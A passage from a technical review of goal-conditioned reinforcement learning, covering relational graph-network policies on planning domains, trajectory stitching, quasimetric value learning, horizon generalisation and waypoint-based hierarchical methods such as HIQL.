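| Spanner (tighten nuts) | up to 4 nuts | up to 12 nuts | 82% | 68% |
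| Grid (keys and locked doors) | smaller | larger | 71% | 79% |
| Logistics (trucks and aircraft) | smaller | larger | 77% | 36% |

The all-actions version reached 100 per cent in six of the ten domains, in some of them with several times as many objects as in training. Results in the cube experiments were far lower, but there the arm also had to carry out every push. None of these tests measures skill stitching, because they change the size of the instances and not the combination of skills.

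The 77 per cent success rate in Logistics is misleading. On the 15 solved instances with a known optimal solution, the policy took 77 times as many steps as necessary. When it sampled its moves according to their probabilities and was allowed to revisit states, it solved only 3 of 22 instances. The ban on revisiting states probably lets a poor policy wander until it finds the goal.

Ståhlberg and colleagues trace most of the failures to two causes outside the learning algorithm. The first is the network's limited expressiveness. In Logistics and Grid it cannot represent a necessary distinction, and in Reward the nearest item can be too far away for 30 layers to reach. The second is a conflict between optimal and general policies. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard in Logistics and Grid, so probably no compact rule is optimal at every size, yet reinforcement learning optimises for the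 shortest one. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) had already described this conflict for methods that learn only values. To the researchers' surprise, the learned policies still solved every test instance in Blocksworld, where finding the shortest solution is also NP-hard.

They tested the diagnosis on Logistics by adding an atom for "this package is in the right city", which raised coverage with the all-actions version from 36 to 91 per cent. Also changing the objective from few steps to a high probability of reaching the goal without going round in circles raised coverage to 100 per cent, with solutions only 11 per cent longer than optimal. Spanner had a different problem. An agent can get into dead ends, and training seems to have sampled too few of them. A version that calculated exact values for the policy solved every instance, but such calculations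 are only feasible for small training instances.

### Two states the network cannot tell apart

Drexler and colleagues give a small example from Logistics. Two cities, c₁ and c₂, each have a truck and an aircraft. Package p₁ has to go to c₁ and p₂ to c₂. In one state, each package is in the truck in its destination city, so two unloading actions finish the task. In the other state, the packages are swapped, and each has to be unloaded, flown to the other city and unloaded again, which takes eight actions in total.

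The network assigns the same value to both states. After one layer, each package's code can show that it is in a truck and has a destination. Each truck's code can show that it holds a package and is in a city. Each city's code can show that a truck and an aircraft are there and that some package must be delivered there. All of this is true in both states. In every later layer, each object receives the same messages as its counterpart in the other state, so additional layers do not help.

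The difference appears only when one follows the atoms around a ring. In the two-step state, the path from p₁ leads to its truck, then to c₁, and back to p₁, because c₁ is p₁'s destination. In the eight-step state, the path from p₁ leads to the truck in c₂, then to c₂, p₂, the truck in c₁, c₁, and back to p₁. The network cannot distinguish two rings of three objects from one ring of six, because each object has the same kinds of neighbours in both.

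To distinguish the two states, the network would have to check whether one package, one truck and one city belong together. This check takes three variables in first-order logic, but these networks can express only what can be written with two variables and counting. Giving each truck a fixed name would separate the two states, but a policy that relies on names would have trouble with trucks that were not in its training data.

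Drexler and colleagues searched small instances of 18 domains for such pairs and found none in 11 of them. In one version of Blocksworld, they found 27 pairs with different distances to the goal among about 110,000 distinct states. Their rarity may explain why networks do so well there despite the limit. Marking each goal atom as already true or still false removed the conflicts in some domains, but not in Logistics. The marking makes no difference in the example above because neither package has been delivered in either state.

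A more general remedy gives codes to pairs of objects. In *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024), the pairs (package, truck) and (truck, city) send a joint message to the pair (package, city), which can also receive information about the destination. Codes for all triples would be impractical, since 50 objects form 125,000 of them. The network therefore combines two pairs only if the objects in each pair occur together in some atom. Trained on the optimal values of small instances, the network raised coverage from 50 to 100 per cent in Logistics and from 45 to 75 per cent in Grid. In Gripper, however, coverage fell from 100 to 61 per cent, perhaps because the many additional messages slowed training.

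### Local messages against attention

In the same work, Ståhlberg and colleagues tested the Edge Transformer, which uses attention to combine all pairs that share an object. In theory it can make the necessary distinctions, but it solved none of the Logistics instances and 5 per cent of the Grid instances. They suspect it failed because the attention weights depend on the number of objects, so larger instances produce values outside the range seen in training. A network that also used all combinations, but took a maximum instead of an attention average, solved 75 per cent of the Logistics instances. This supports their explanation, though that network still did worse than the one with selected combinations.

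Nyberg and Johnson (2025) made a similar comparison with reinforcement learning. Their software library, Vejde, turns a database of facts into a graph and trains a message-passing policy on it. They used eight domains with ten instances each, including road traffic and computer networks in which machines fail at random. They trained on half of the instances and tested on the rest. A score of 0 is no better than acting at random or doing nothing, and a score of 1 matches the best method in the comparison.

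Vejde averaged about 0.5 on unseen instances. MLPs trained separately on each test instance averaged slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant. Prost, a planner that simulates thousands of futures before each move, scored 0.43 points higher than Vejde. In the Elevators domain, Vejde scored 0.87 after imitating Prost and 0.00 after reinforcement learning, so the network could represent a good policy that reinforcement learning failed to find. Nyberg and Johnson split the instances at random, so the test instances were not always larger than the training ones, which makes the results weaker evidence of extrapolation than those for Blocksworld.

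When Nyberg and Johnson replaced local messages with attention over the whole graph, the average score after reinforcement learning fell to about 0.2. The two networks had about the same number of parameters, and the attention weights accounted for the distance between nodes. Nyberg and Johnson call their attention version "somewhat basic", and they had chosen the training settings for the local network, so a better version might close part of the gap.

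These results are consistent with the success of attention with cubes. An arm that receives only positions or images has to learn which cubes affect each other, and attention lets it do so. Here the atoms already indicate which objects are related, so comparing the unrelated objects too mostly adds irrelevant information.

### Larger training instances and faster choices

The actor-critic experiments needed training instances small enough to list every state. Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, removed this restriction with hindsight experience replay, the method that treats a failed episode as a success for a different goal. They compared three ways of choosing the new goal. If the agent has to build a tower of four particular blocks and gets only two of them right, the new goal can be:

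- the entire final state, including blocks that have nothing to do with the task;
- the part of the original goal that it achieved, here the two correct blocks;
- any structure of the same form, such as a stack of two other blocks.

In the second and third versions, the agent created its own curriculum, because the goals grew as it improved. After training on 2 to 14 blocks, both versions solved all test instances with 20 to 50 blocks. Ståhlberg and Geffner report overall coverage of 51.0, 82.4 and 78.6 per cent for the three versions, against 80.8 per cent for LAMA, a standard planner that can backtrack. These totals count five domains twice, because each had two training sets. When each of the ten domains is counted once, using the full training sets, the second version solved 77.1 per cent and LAMA 71.3 per cent.

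The failures show that success still depends heavily on exploration. In Delivery, the best version solved 12 per cent, while the earlier method had solved nearly everything. Random moves almost never bring two packages to the same place, so the agent usually learned to deliver only one. The earlier method drew its training states from the whole instance, which must have included states with most of the packages already delivered.

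Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, examined a different weakness, the computation needed to choose a move. A policy based on state values has to process every possible next state, and the number of these grows with the size of the instance. A Q-function can score all actions after processing only the current state, if each action is added to the graph as an object linked to the objects it affects. On the same set of states, this reduced the relational network's average computing time from 3.3 hours to 0.7.

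Müller and colleagues trained networks on optimal plans from a planner, without reinforcement learning. At first the Q-functions generalised badly, because the plans contain a target value only for the action that the planner took. The networks learned these values well but gave almost the same value to every other action. They fixed this by adding a penalty whenever another action's estimated distance to the goal was less than one step above the optimum. If the goal is five steps away, the planner's action has a target of 5 and every other action should have a value of at least 6.

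The next table shows five of the ten domains. It gives the largest number of objects each method reached before its average coverage fell below 30 per cent. The test stopped at 100 objects.

| Domain | Objects in training | State values | Plain Q-function | Q-function with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2–16 | 52 | 5 | 54 |
| Floortile | 7–18 | 8 | 8 | 60 |
| Rovers | 10–26 | 53 | 36 | 100 |
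| Transport | 6–38 | 72 | 46 | 100 |
| Logistics | 6–40 | 47 | 50 | 100 |

The three methods used the same type of network, so relational structure alone does not ensure extrapolation, and the training signal also has a large effect. The result for Logistics suggests that states the network cannot tell apart need not be a serious problem in typical instances. On the difficult test sets of a 2023 planning competition, the best Q-functions solved 59.7 per cent of instances, compared with 54.9 per cent for a version of LAMA that had one minute per instance. This is impressive for a policy that never searches, but far from solving every instance of a domain.

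### Where the relations come from

The main objection is that someone has to supply the relations. In all of these experiments the agent receives a correct list of atoms, whereas a robot has to work out from a camera image whether one cube is on another. The actor-critic policies also need to know every possible next state. The atoms leave out physical detail as well. In Blocksworld, placing the fiftieth block is no harder than placing the second, but Li and colleagues' simulated arm had trouble with taller towers, probably because they were less stable.

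The choice of relations can also determine whether learning succeeds. In one test by Ståhlberg and colleagues, a robot had to navigate a small grid with blocked cells. The ordinary relational network can learn such tasks when every cell is an object and an atom links neighbouring cells. When the objects were the row and column numbers instead, it solved only 60 per cent of the test grids, although the description contained the same information. Similarly, researchers added the atom that made the network succeed on Logistics after working out what it was missing, so the generalisation was partly their work.

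The network with codes for pairs partly answers this objection. It solved all the test grids and Logistics instances although nobody specified which relations to combine, but it still needed the basic relations. Nyberg and Johnson argue that a list of object types and relations is a much lighter requirement than a full model of how the environment works, and that many organisations already keep their data in this form. They are interested in defending computer networks, where system logs usually list machines, alerts and connections. They acknowledge that these records may not match the real system, which would make the problem harder than any in their tests. For robots, Ståhlberg and colleagues point to methods that learn predicates and action rules from images or from the structure of the state space, but their experiments use hand-written ones.

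## The case that stitching comes from the learning rule

The three preceding views are about the structure of the network. According to a fourth view, trajectory stitching depends mainly on training, specifically on how an agent learns the values of states and actions. If so, one agent may reach a goal that no recording connects to the start while another, with the same network and recordings, cannot. Most of the evidence comes from mazes and walking robots rather than from tabletop tasks with many cubes.

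### Pairs from one trajectory and pairs from two

The clearest failures to stitch come from methods that learn by imitation. They take a state and an action from a recording, treat a later state from that recording as the goal, and train the policy to repeat the action when it receives that state and goal. Ghugare and colleagues studied two such methods, neither of which learns a Q-function: RvS, which uses an MLP, and the Decision Transformer, which also takes in the last few states and actions.

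Their definition of stitching compares two ways of drawing a start and a goal. Suppose that several policies β₁, β₂, … collected the data, each in its own part of a maze, and that the dataset does not show which policy made which trajectory. The first way is to follow one of these policies and take both the start and the goal from its trajectory. Imitation trains on such pairs. The second way is to follow a joined policy β, which mixes the actions of all the policies at every state:

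β(a | s) = Σₕ p(h | s) βₕ(a | s)

Here p(h | s) is the probability that policy h is in control when the state is s. The joined policy can follow one of the original policies as far as a crossing and another one from there. It visits each single state as often as the original policies do together, but it does not produce the same pairs of start and goal. Ghugare and colleagues measure stitching by the difference in performance:

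gap = E[f(s, g)] over pairs from β − E[f(s, g)] over pairs from a single βₕ

where f(s, g) is the agent's success rate when it starts at s with goal g. An agent that stitches well has a gap close to zero. (So does an agent that fails everywhere, so the gap is only informative if the agent succeeds on the training pairs.)

An example with five states illustrates the definition. One policy starts at state 1 and moves right, through state 3 to state 4. The other starts at state 2 and moves up, through state 3 to state 5. No recorded trajectory goes from state 2 to state 4, although the route 2 → 3 → 4 exists. The joined policy turns right at state 3 half of the time. If each step multiplies the weight of later states by γ = 0.98, state 4 makes up γ²/2, or 48 per cent, of the weighted visits from state 2 onwards under the joined policy, compared with zero in the recordings.

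Imitation is not guaranteed to succeed on this pair. In the toy problem described earlier, the shortcuts "go up in state 2" and "go right when the goal is 4" both fit the data perfectly, but only the first leads to state 4.

TD learning can settle the matter. With a reward of 1 for arriving at state 4, the first policy's recordings give Q(3, right) = 1. The update for going up from state 2 then uses the best value at state 3:

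Q(2, up) ← 0 + 0.98 × max(Q(3, right), Q(3, up)) = 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

The value has passed back from state 4 through state 3 to state 2.

The result depends on which action the update uses at state 3. Every recording that starts at state 2 continues upwards, and Q(3, up) is 0 for goal 4. An update that used only the next action in the same recording would give Q(2, up) = 0.98 × 0 = 0, and the critic would not stitch. To stitch, it has to use either the best action at state 3, as above, or an average over all the actions that either policy took there. The average gives Q(2, up) = 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. Ghugare and colleagues count both versions as able to stitch.

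### Why more recordings do not help

Even if the two policies produced a million more trajectories, none would go from state 2 to state 4. The usual guarantees of supervised learning apply when test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. More data therefore makes imitation more reliable on pairs such as 1 and 4, but does not guarantee that it will work on 2 and 4. The dataset contains both halves of the route from 2 to 4, but the learning method has to join them.

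Ghugare and colleagues checked this with the Decision Transformer on mazes they designed to test stitching. Training on ten times as much data (10 million transitions) hardly improved its success on unseen pairs, and adding layers made no difference. Data from a third policy that sometimes turned right after coming from state 2 would help, but the pair would then be in the training set, so reaching state 4 from state 2 would no longer require stitching.

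### Swapping goals between trajectories

Imitation can also learn from such pairs if the designer creates them artificially. Ghugare and colleagues do this by swapping goals between trajectories that pass close to each other:

1. Before training, sort all recorded states into groups of similar states. They used a standard clustering method with 20 groups for the smallest maze, 40 for the medium one and 80 for the largest.
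2. Take a training example, consisting of a state, an action and a goal from later in the same trajectory.
3. With a probability of 50 per cent, pick a random state from the goal's group. It usually belongs to another trajectory.
4. Replace the goal with a state from later in that other trajectory, and keep the original action.

In the five-state example, the recordings contain the lesson "in state 2, with goal 3, go up". State 3 also occurs in the other policy's trajectory, where state 4 follows it. The swap replaces goal 3 with goal 4, which produces the missing lesson, "in state 2, with goal 4, go up".

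They tested the method in ten environments, and it improved success on unseen pairs by a factor of up to 2.5. With positions as input, both RvS and the Decision Transformer improved on five of six mazes. With images as input, RvS improved on all four tasks and the Decision Transformer on three, even though similarity was measured only by the difference between pixel values. One image task resembles skill stitching, because the agent has to collect two keys, but the recordings come from one policy that collected only the first key and another that collected only the second.

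A single swap joins two trajectories. Ghugare and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the new goals follow approximately the same distribution as those of a policy that switches once between recorded behaviours. Longer chains, such as those in OGBench's mazes, need either more swaps or a network that generalises from shorter chains.

Swapping also relies on a good measure of similarity. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close together, but an agent cannot step from one to the other. The method does not compare routes either. If one recording goes east from A to B, and another goes west from B past A to C, a swap can teach the agent to go east from A to reach C. TD learning would favour the direct route west, because it assigns a higher value to reaching the goal sooner.

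### A reply from imitation learning

In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) try to get the benefit of values without TD updates. Their policy imitates recorded actions, but it takes as input the state, the goal and a number representing how likely the agent is to reach the goal.

A generative model first estimates this number for the recorded states and actions. A network then uses expectile regression, which is least squares with unequal weights, to learn the highest value that the data support for each state and goal. With a setting of 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when the prediction is too low as when it is too high, so the prediction moves towards the top of the recorded range. At test time the policy receives this high value as its third input, so it imitates the actions that had high estimates.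 No estimate depends on the model's own estimate for a later state, which avoids a common source of instability in TD learning.

Their example has the same crossing as the one from Ghugare and colleagues. They assign a probability of 1/2 to reaching the goal by going up from the start and 0 to going right, so a policy conditioned on 1/2 goes up. However, 1/2 is the probability under the joined policy. The generative model trains on goals from the same trajectory, where the goal never follows the start, so a model that fitted these data perfectly would give 0 for both actions. Any stitching therefore seems to depend on how the model generalises between similar states, which the example does not establish.

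The method works fairly well. It beat goal swapping on all of Ghugare and colleagues' point mazes, where paths learned with swapped goals often ran through walls. Lei and colleagues also tested a version on six AntMaze datasets from D4RL, with a maximum total score of about 600. The Decision Transformer scored 126.3 and the new method 316.4, while the TD methods scored 371.2 (CQL) and 432.0 (IQL). On the two datasets for the largest maze, the Decision Transformer scored 0 on both, the new method 38.2 and 30.2, and IQL 53.5 and 53.0. The extra input closes much of the gap to TD learning, but these scores are the best from each run, and they are weak evidence of stitching because D4RL's training and test pairs overlap. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also found that Monte Carlo methods can stitch to some extent, so stitching is not exclusive to TD methods.

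### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

Another approach builds stitching into how the agent represents values. If every step gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting and actions are deterministic, the best possible value of a state is minus the number of steps on the shortest route to the goal. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) uses this link between values and distances, which goes back to a 2023 method called quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL).

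A quasimetric is a distance that need not be the same in both directions. It is zero from a state to itself, positive between different states, and obeys the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

for every waypoint w. The distance from s to g can never exceed the length of a detour through w. Dropping symmetry is important for robots, because knocking over a tower takes one push and rebuilding it takes many.

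A network can have this property by design. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a form in which the network turns every state into a list of numbers and a fixed formula computes the distance from two such lists. With a single number per state, x for the start and y for the goal, the formula is

d(x, y) = max(0, x − y) + |x − y|

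The distance from 1 to 0 is 2, and the distance from 0 to 1 is 1. Both terms obey the triangle inequality whatever numbers the network produces, so their sum does too. The inequality therefore holds before any training, as *NFTR* (2026) points out, but the distances can still be completely wrong.

The inequality links recordings that share a state. If training ensures that every recorded step has a distance of at most 1, then d(2, 3) ≤ 1 and d(3, 4) ≤ 1 in the five-state example, so d(2, 4) ≤ 2 even though the network was never updated on that unseen pair. Training also has to raise distances where the recordings do not keep them low, because a network that gave almost zero for every pair would satisfy the same limits.

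### From ten steps to eighty

In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) ask when a policy that has learned to reach near goals can also reach distant ones, an ability they call horizon generalisation. Formally, a policy has this ability if being optimal for all start-goal pairs less than some distance c apart implies that it is optimal for all pairs.

Their explanation rests on a second property, planning invariance. A policy is planning-invariant if it takes the same action for the final goal as for a waypoint on the way there:

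π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

where a planner chooses w so that d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g), meaning that w lies on a shortest route. A driver from London to Edinburgh who takes the same roads out of London as for York is planning-invariant, provided that York is on the shortest route. Such a policy gains nothing from a planner that supplies waypoints.

A policy that always picks the action with the shortest remaining distance has this property. Write d(s, a, g) for the distance to g after committing to action a in state s, and let a be the best action for the waypoint, so that d(s, a, w) = d(s, w). By the triangle inequality,

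d(s, a, g) ≤ d(s, a, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g)

No action can do better than d(s, g), so a is also a best action for the final goal. (If several actions are equally good, the policy has to choose among them consistently.)

Myers and colleagues then prove horizon generalisation by repeated doubling. Suppose that, from every state, the policy is optimal for every goal up to 10 steps away.

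- For a goal 20 steps away, there is a waypoint 10 steps along a shortest route. The policy acts optimally for the waypoint, and by planning invariance the same action is optimal for the goal. After this step the goal is 19 steps away, and the argument applies again with a new waypoint, until the agent arrives.
- The policy is now optimal up to 20 steps. A goal 40 steps away has a waypoint 20 steps along the route, so the policy is optimal up to 40 steps.
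- The same argument extends the range to 80 steps, then 160, until it covers every reachable goal.

The proof needs distances that add up along shortest routes, as true distances do, and the triangle inequality alone does not guarantee this. Suppose a learned distance in a corridor is exact up to 10 steps but is 10 for everything further away. It obeys the triangle inequality, and an agent that follows it reaches all near goals. For a goal 80 steps away, however, the learned distance stays at 10 whether the agent steps forwards or backwards, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Myers and colleagues define their policy with true distances, so their theorem shows what a well-trained quasimetric could achieve, not that training will produce one.

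Learned distances are never exact, and *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for approximate distances when the policy receives the direction of travel as an input. If every distance is within δ of the true one and the waypoint adds at most ε to the route, the directions towards the waypoint and towards the goal differ by an amount on the order of √δ + √ε, so an error of 0.01 can have an effect on the order of 0.1. The result also assumes that distances vary smoothly, which is doubtful at the moment a gripper touches a cube.

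### Mazes, an ant and a humanoid

In their first experiment, Myers and colleagues used a small maze and no neural network. They recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps each, and only 14 per cent of all start-goal pairs appeared together in the same walk. An agent that used the average travel times from these walks did much worse on distant goals than on near ones. They then replaced each travel time with that of the quickest route through any other state, and repeated this until nothing changed. With the corrected times, success hardly fell with distance, and adding a planner brought no further benefit, as the theory predicts.

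They repeated the test with neural networks trained by contrastive learning, in which the network learns to distinguish states that followed in a trajectory from states picked at random. To measure horizon generalisation, they estimated η, the share of its success rate that an agent keeps when the distance doubles. CMD-1, the method with a quasimetric network, had an η of about 0.8. Networks that used the ordinary straight-line distance between two codes had an η of about 0.5, and one that used an MLP did worse. If η stays constant, an agent that always succeeds at 10 steps would succeed at 80 steps (three doublings) about 51 per cent of the time with η = 0.8 (0.8³) and 12.5 per cent of the time with η = 0.5. Even the best network is therefore far from the perfect generalisation described in the theorem.

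Methods with more planning invariance generally had a higher η. The exception was an agent that acted at random. It is perfectly planning-invariant because it ignores the goal, but it often fails even on near goals, so it has no skill to extend to distant ones.

The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged ant on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Both the learning algorithm and the form of the distance function affected the results, and no method generalised perfectly. CMD-1 again generalised better than a standard network in a winding maze for the ant and in a task with a humanoid. All of these tasks involve moving a single body, and Myers and colleagues leave robotic manipulation to future work.

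The results do not make TD learning unnecessary. When values are stored in a table with one entry per pair of states, TD learning should produce planning invariance by itself once it converges. With neural networks, it may converge slowly or not at all. In one test, Myers and colleagues trained two networks without TD updates and measured how far their values were from satisfying the TD equation. The network with better horizon generalisation had the smaller error throughout training, so a suitable structure might also make TD learning easier.

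Zheng and colleagues combine the two ideas by training a quasimetric network with jumps of varying length along a trajectory. If a recorded waypoint lies k steps ahead, the distance from the current state and action to any goal should be about k plus the distance from the waypoint to that goal. One-step updates alone were not enough to learn good distances. In OGBench's "stitch" mazes, the method handled test routes up to ten times longer than the training trajectories. It also joined several recorded skills on a real robot arm.

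### Learning short stretches first

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, reduce the build-up of errors in TD learning by controlling the order in which the critic learns. In their method, DCRL, the value of reaching a goal in k steps is γᵏ, so the value of a recorded route is the product of the values of its two halves:

V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

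The method repeatedly halves a recorded stretch until only single steps remain, then trains the values from the shortest pieces to the longest. With γ = 0.98, a stretch of eight steps starts as eight single steps worth 0.98 each. These combine into four pieces worth 0.960 each, then two worth 0.922, then one worth 0.851. Information spreads across eight steps in three rounds and across 1,024 steps in ten, whereas ordinary one-step TD learning would need 1,023 rounds for the longer stretch.

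This half of the method learns only the lengths of recorded routes, so it does not stitch. A second, cross-trajectory update does the stitching. It takes a goal from anywhere in the dataset and moves the value of the current state towards γⁿ times the value of the state n steps later, giving more weight to errors where the estimate is too low. This is TD learning with longer steps. On ten standard OGBench tasks, the full method scored 68 per cent, compared with 45 per cent without the cross-trajectory update and 39 per cent without the recursive ordering.

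The order of training matters a great deal in long tasks. In a giant humanoid maze, where an episode lasts up to 4,000 steps, success fell from 93 to 18 per cent when the method trained long stretches before short ones. The next table gives the success rates, in per cent, of DCRL and three other methods on OGBench's longest tasks. SHARSA is a hierarchical method, with a separate policy that proposes waypoints. Each dataset contains a billion transitions, except the one for four cubes, which has 100 million.

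| Task | TD with n steps | QRL | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 78 | 3 | 42 | 93 |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 92 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 53 | 0 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 21 | 0 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 49 | 1 | 55 | 64 |

DCRL has the best average, but it does much worse than SHARSA on cubes. With eight cubes, DCRL solved one of the five test goals in 23 per cent of attempts and never solved the other four. The cube tasks have much shorter episodes than the humanoid maze, so their difficulty cannot come only from the number of steps, as Jeon and Lee acknowledge. QRL scored near zero, so a network with the triangle inequality built in can still fail to learn useful distances.

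They also tested a sequence of four actions in CALVIN, a simulated robot environment. After learning from 1,239 recordings of varied activity, a robot arm has to open a drawer, switch on a light bulb, move a slider and switch on an LED. DCRL completed the whole sequence in 8.5 per cent of attempts. The best hierarchical method completed it in 3 per cent, and the other non-hierarchical methods never completed it. Learning values in a better order helps with such combinations, but they remain far from reliable.

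DCRL assumes that actions have deterministic results. If a push sometimes fails, the average value of a route is generally not the product of the average values of its halves, because luck in the first half can affect the second.

### When near goals are not easy

The doubling proof assumes that the policy has mastered near goals. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) found that ordinary training can undermine this. Policies were trained on OGBench's cube and Scene tasks with goals at various distances. At test time a perfect planner supplied a series of near waypoints, so the policy never had to aim at anything distant. Policies that learned by imitation still did much worse if their training had included more distant goals. Policies that also used learned values had the same problem to a lesser degree.

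A distant goal reveals little about the next action. Suppose the recordings show an arm putting three cubes in place in random order. A goal scene from just after the first placement shows which cube the arm moved first, but the final scene does not, because all six orders lead to it. A policy trained mostly on distant goals learns to act on the current state and largely ignore the goal, and it still does so when the goal is near. Learned values reduce the problem by providing a second source of information about which action suits the goal.

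Zhou, Dong and Kao partly repaired the damage by first training a policy on near goals only. They then trained a second policy on goals at all distances, penalising it when small changes in the state affected its actions differently from how they affected the first policy's actions. This improved results across 16 environments, most of all in tasks with several objects.

### Scenes with an unseen number of entities

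Even with perfect training, the theorem of Myers and colleagues requires the policy to reach near goals from every state. The policy can skip practice only on distant pairs. The 4 by 4 grid with six identical boxes has about 64 million pairs of current and desired arrangements. If a near goal is one that moves a single box, each of the 8,008 arrangements has 6 × 10 = 60 near goals. The resulting 480,480 pairs are less than 1 per cent of the total, but the policy still has to succeed in every arrangement.

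An agent trained on three cubes has never been in a scene with four and has not mastered even the nearest goals there, so the proof's starting assumption does not hold. Waypoints do not help, because every state on the way to the goal also has four cubes. The theorem therefore does not imply extrapolation to more cubes. The same objection applies when an agent is trained on cubes alone and switches alone, then tested on both together. Pushing followed by stacking is closer to what the theorem covers, because the same two cubes are on the table in both training tasks.

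Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude unseen states, unless further assumptions are made about the task's symmetries. A network that applies the same weights to every cube builds in such an assumption. If it could reach near goals as easily with six cubes as with three, a good learning rule could extend that ability to distant goals. So far these networks have only partly achieved this, since even the Entity Interaction Transformer placed each cube less reliably as the number of cubes grew.

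## The case for generating intermediate waypoints

A policy that reliably reaches near goals can still fail on distant ones. The learning rules in the previous section address this by making value estimates for distant goals more accurate. A fifth view is that a long task should be split up rather than left to one network. One part of the system proposes a waypoint within easy reach, a simpler policy goes there, and this repeats until the goal itself is close enough. To rearrange three cubes, an agent might first aim for a state where only the red cube has moved, then one where the red and blue cubes are in place, and then the goal.

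A perfectly planning-invariant policy would gain nothing from waypoints, because it would already take the right first step. Learned policies fall short of that, partly because their value estimates give little guidance when the goal is far away.

### Why a distant goal gives weak guidance

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) explains why distant goals are a problem for a value function V(s, g), which estimates the return from state s when the goal is g. To choose an action, a policy compares the values of the states it could reach next. If the goal is far away, these values are almost equal, because the agent can undo a wrong step with the next one. Learned values also contain errors, which tend to grow with distance and can easily hide such small differences.

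Their example is an agent in a corridor that moves one place left or right at each step. Every step costs a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the true value is minus the distance to the goal. If the goal is T steps to the right, a step to the right leads to a value of −(T − 1) and a step to the left to −(T + 1). The difference is 2, however far away the goal is. Now suppose that each learned value has an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is σ times the true value. The agent then picks the wrong direction with probability

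P(wrong) = Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With σ = 0.1, the agent errs 8 per cent of the time when the goal is 10 steps away. At 100 steps it errs 44 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

A waypoint k steps away splits the decision in two. The agent first compares the values of the places k steps to its left and right, given the distant goal. It then decides which single step leads towards the better place. The probability of a wrong action is at most

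Φ(−√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1))) + Φ(−√2 / (σ√(k² + 1)))

For a goal 100 steps away and a waypoint 10 steps away, both terms are 8 per cent, so the agent errs at most 16 per cent of the time. It uses the same faulty value function as before, but improves because it compares places 20 steps apart when the goal is distant, and compares neighbouring places only when the target is near. With waypoints 50 steps away, the bound rises to 39 per cent, because the waypoint is then too distant to guide single steps.

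The example leaves out discounting, which weakens the signal further. With γ = 0.99, one step towards a goal raises the value by about 0.91 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by only about 0.05 when it is 300 steps away.

The calculation probably exaggerates the problem. A neural network tends to make similar errors on neighbouring states, and these errors partly cancel when a policy compares those states. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may not be independent, but when they measured learned values in mazes that the agent sees as images, the noise generally grew with distance. For goals at least 50 steps away in unseen mazes, a policy without waypoints picked the correct action 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for HIQL.

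### Two policies from one value function

HIQL, or hierarchical implicit Q-learning, first learns V from recordings with a version of IQL, the TD method for fixed datasets. It then trains two policies by weighted imitation. The high-level policy receives the current state and the goal, and learns to predict the state that followed k steps later in the recording. The low-level policy receives the current state and that later state, and learns to predict the recorded action. Each example counts according to how much progress it made:

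weight of a waypoint = exp(β [V(sₜ₊ₖ, g) − V(sₜ, g)])

weight of an action = exp(β [V(sₜ₊₁, sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ)])

The constant β controls how selective the imitation is. With β = 1, a waypoint that raises the value by 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged. For images, the high-level policy predicts a short code for the waypoint, taken from an inner layer of the value network, rather than a whole image.

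Only the low-level policy needs training data labelled with the recorded agent's actions. The rest of the system can learn from video alone. When Park and colleagues removed the action labels from three quarters of the recordings, success in a large ant maze stayed at about 88 per cent, but in a larger one it fell from 53 to 38 per cent.

HIQL assumes that actions have predictable results. Its value function does not take actions as input, so it cannot distinguish a good outcome caused by an action from one caused by luck. If a cube sometimes slides into place by chance, HIQL may overestimate the value of being near the cube.

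### A lead in mazes that does not extend to cubes

*MSPR*, the 2026 work on representations, compared HIQL with eight methods without waypoints on five of OGBench's "stitch" datasets. On the three with positions as input, HIQL averaged 87 per cent, while the best method without waypoints, *MSPR* itself, averaged 61 per cent. On the two with images, the averages were 57 and 49 per cent. The largest gap was in a humanoid maze, where HIQL scored 89 per cent and *MSPR* 46. In the point maze, however, QRL, the quasimetric method, scored 80 per cent and HIQL 78.

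All five datasets are mazes, however, and the three with positions are of medium size. On OGBench's ordinary cube datasets, with positions as input, HIQL reached only 16 per cent with one cube and 6 per cent with two, while a goal-conditioned version of IQL without waypoints reached 60 and 42 per cent. (With images of a single cube, HIQL did well, at 81 per cent, so its weakness with cubes is not uniform.)

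In Haramati and colleagues' tests with three cubes, the HIQL-based agent never succeeded from images. Plain IQL never did either, so part of the cause must be the image encodings or the network, which treated the whole scene as one vector. But the waypoints must have hurt performance when the task was to stack three cubes from exact positions, because HIQL scored 0 per cent there and plain IQL scored 19.3 per cent.

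### Sampling waypoints and checking them

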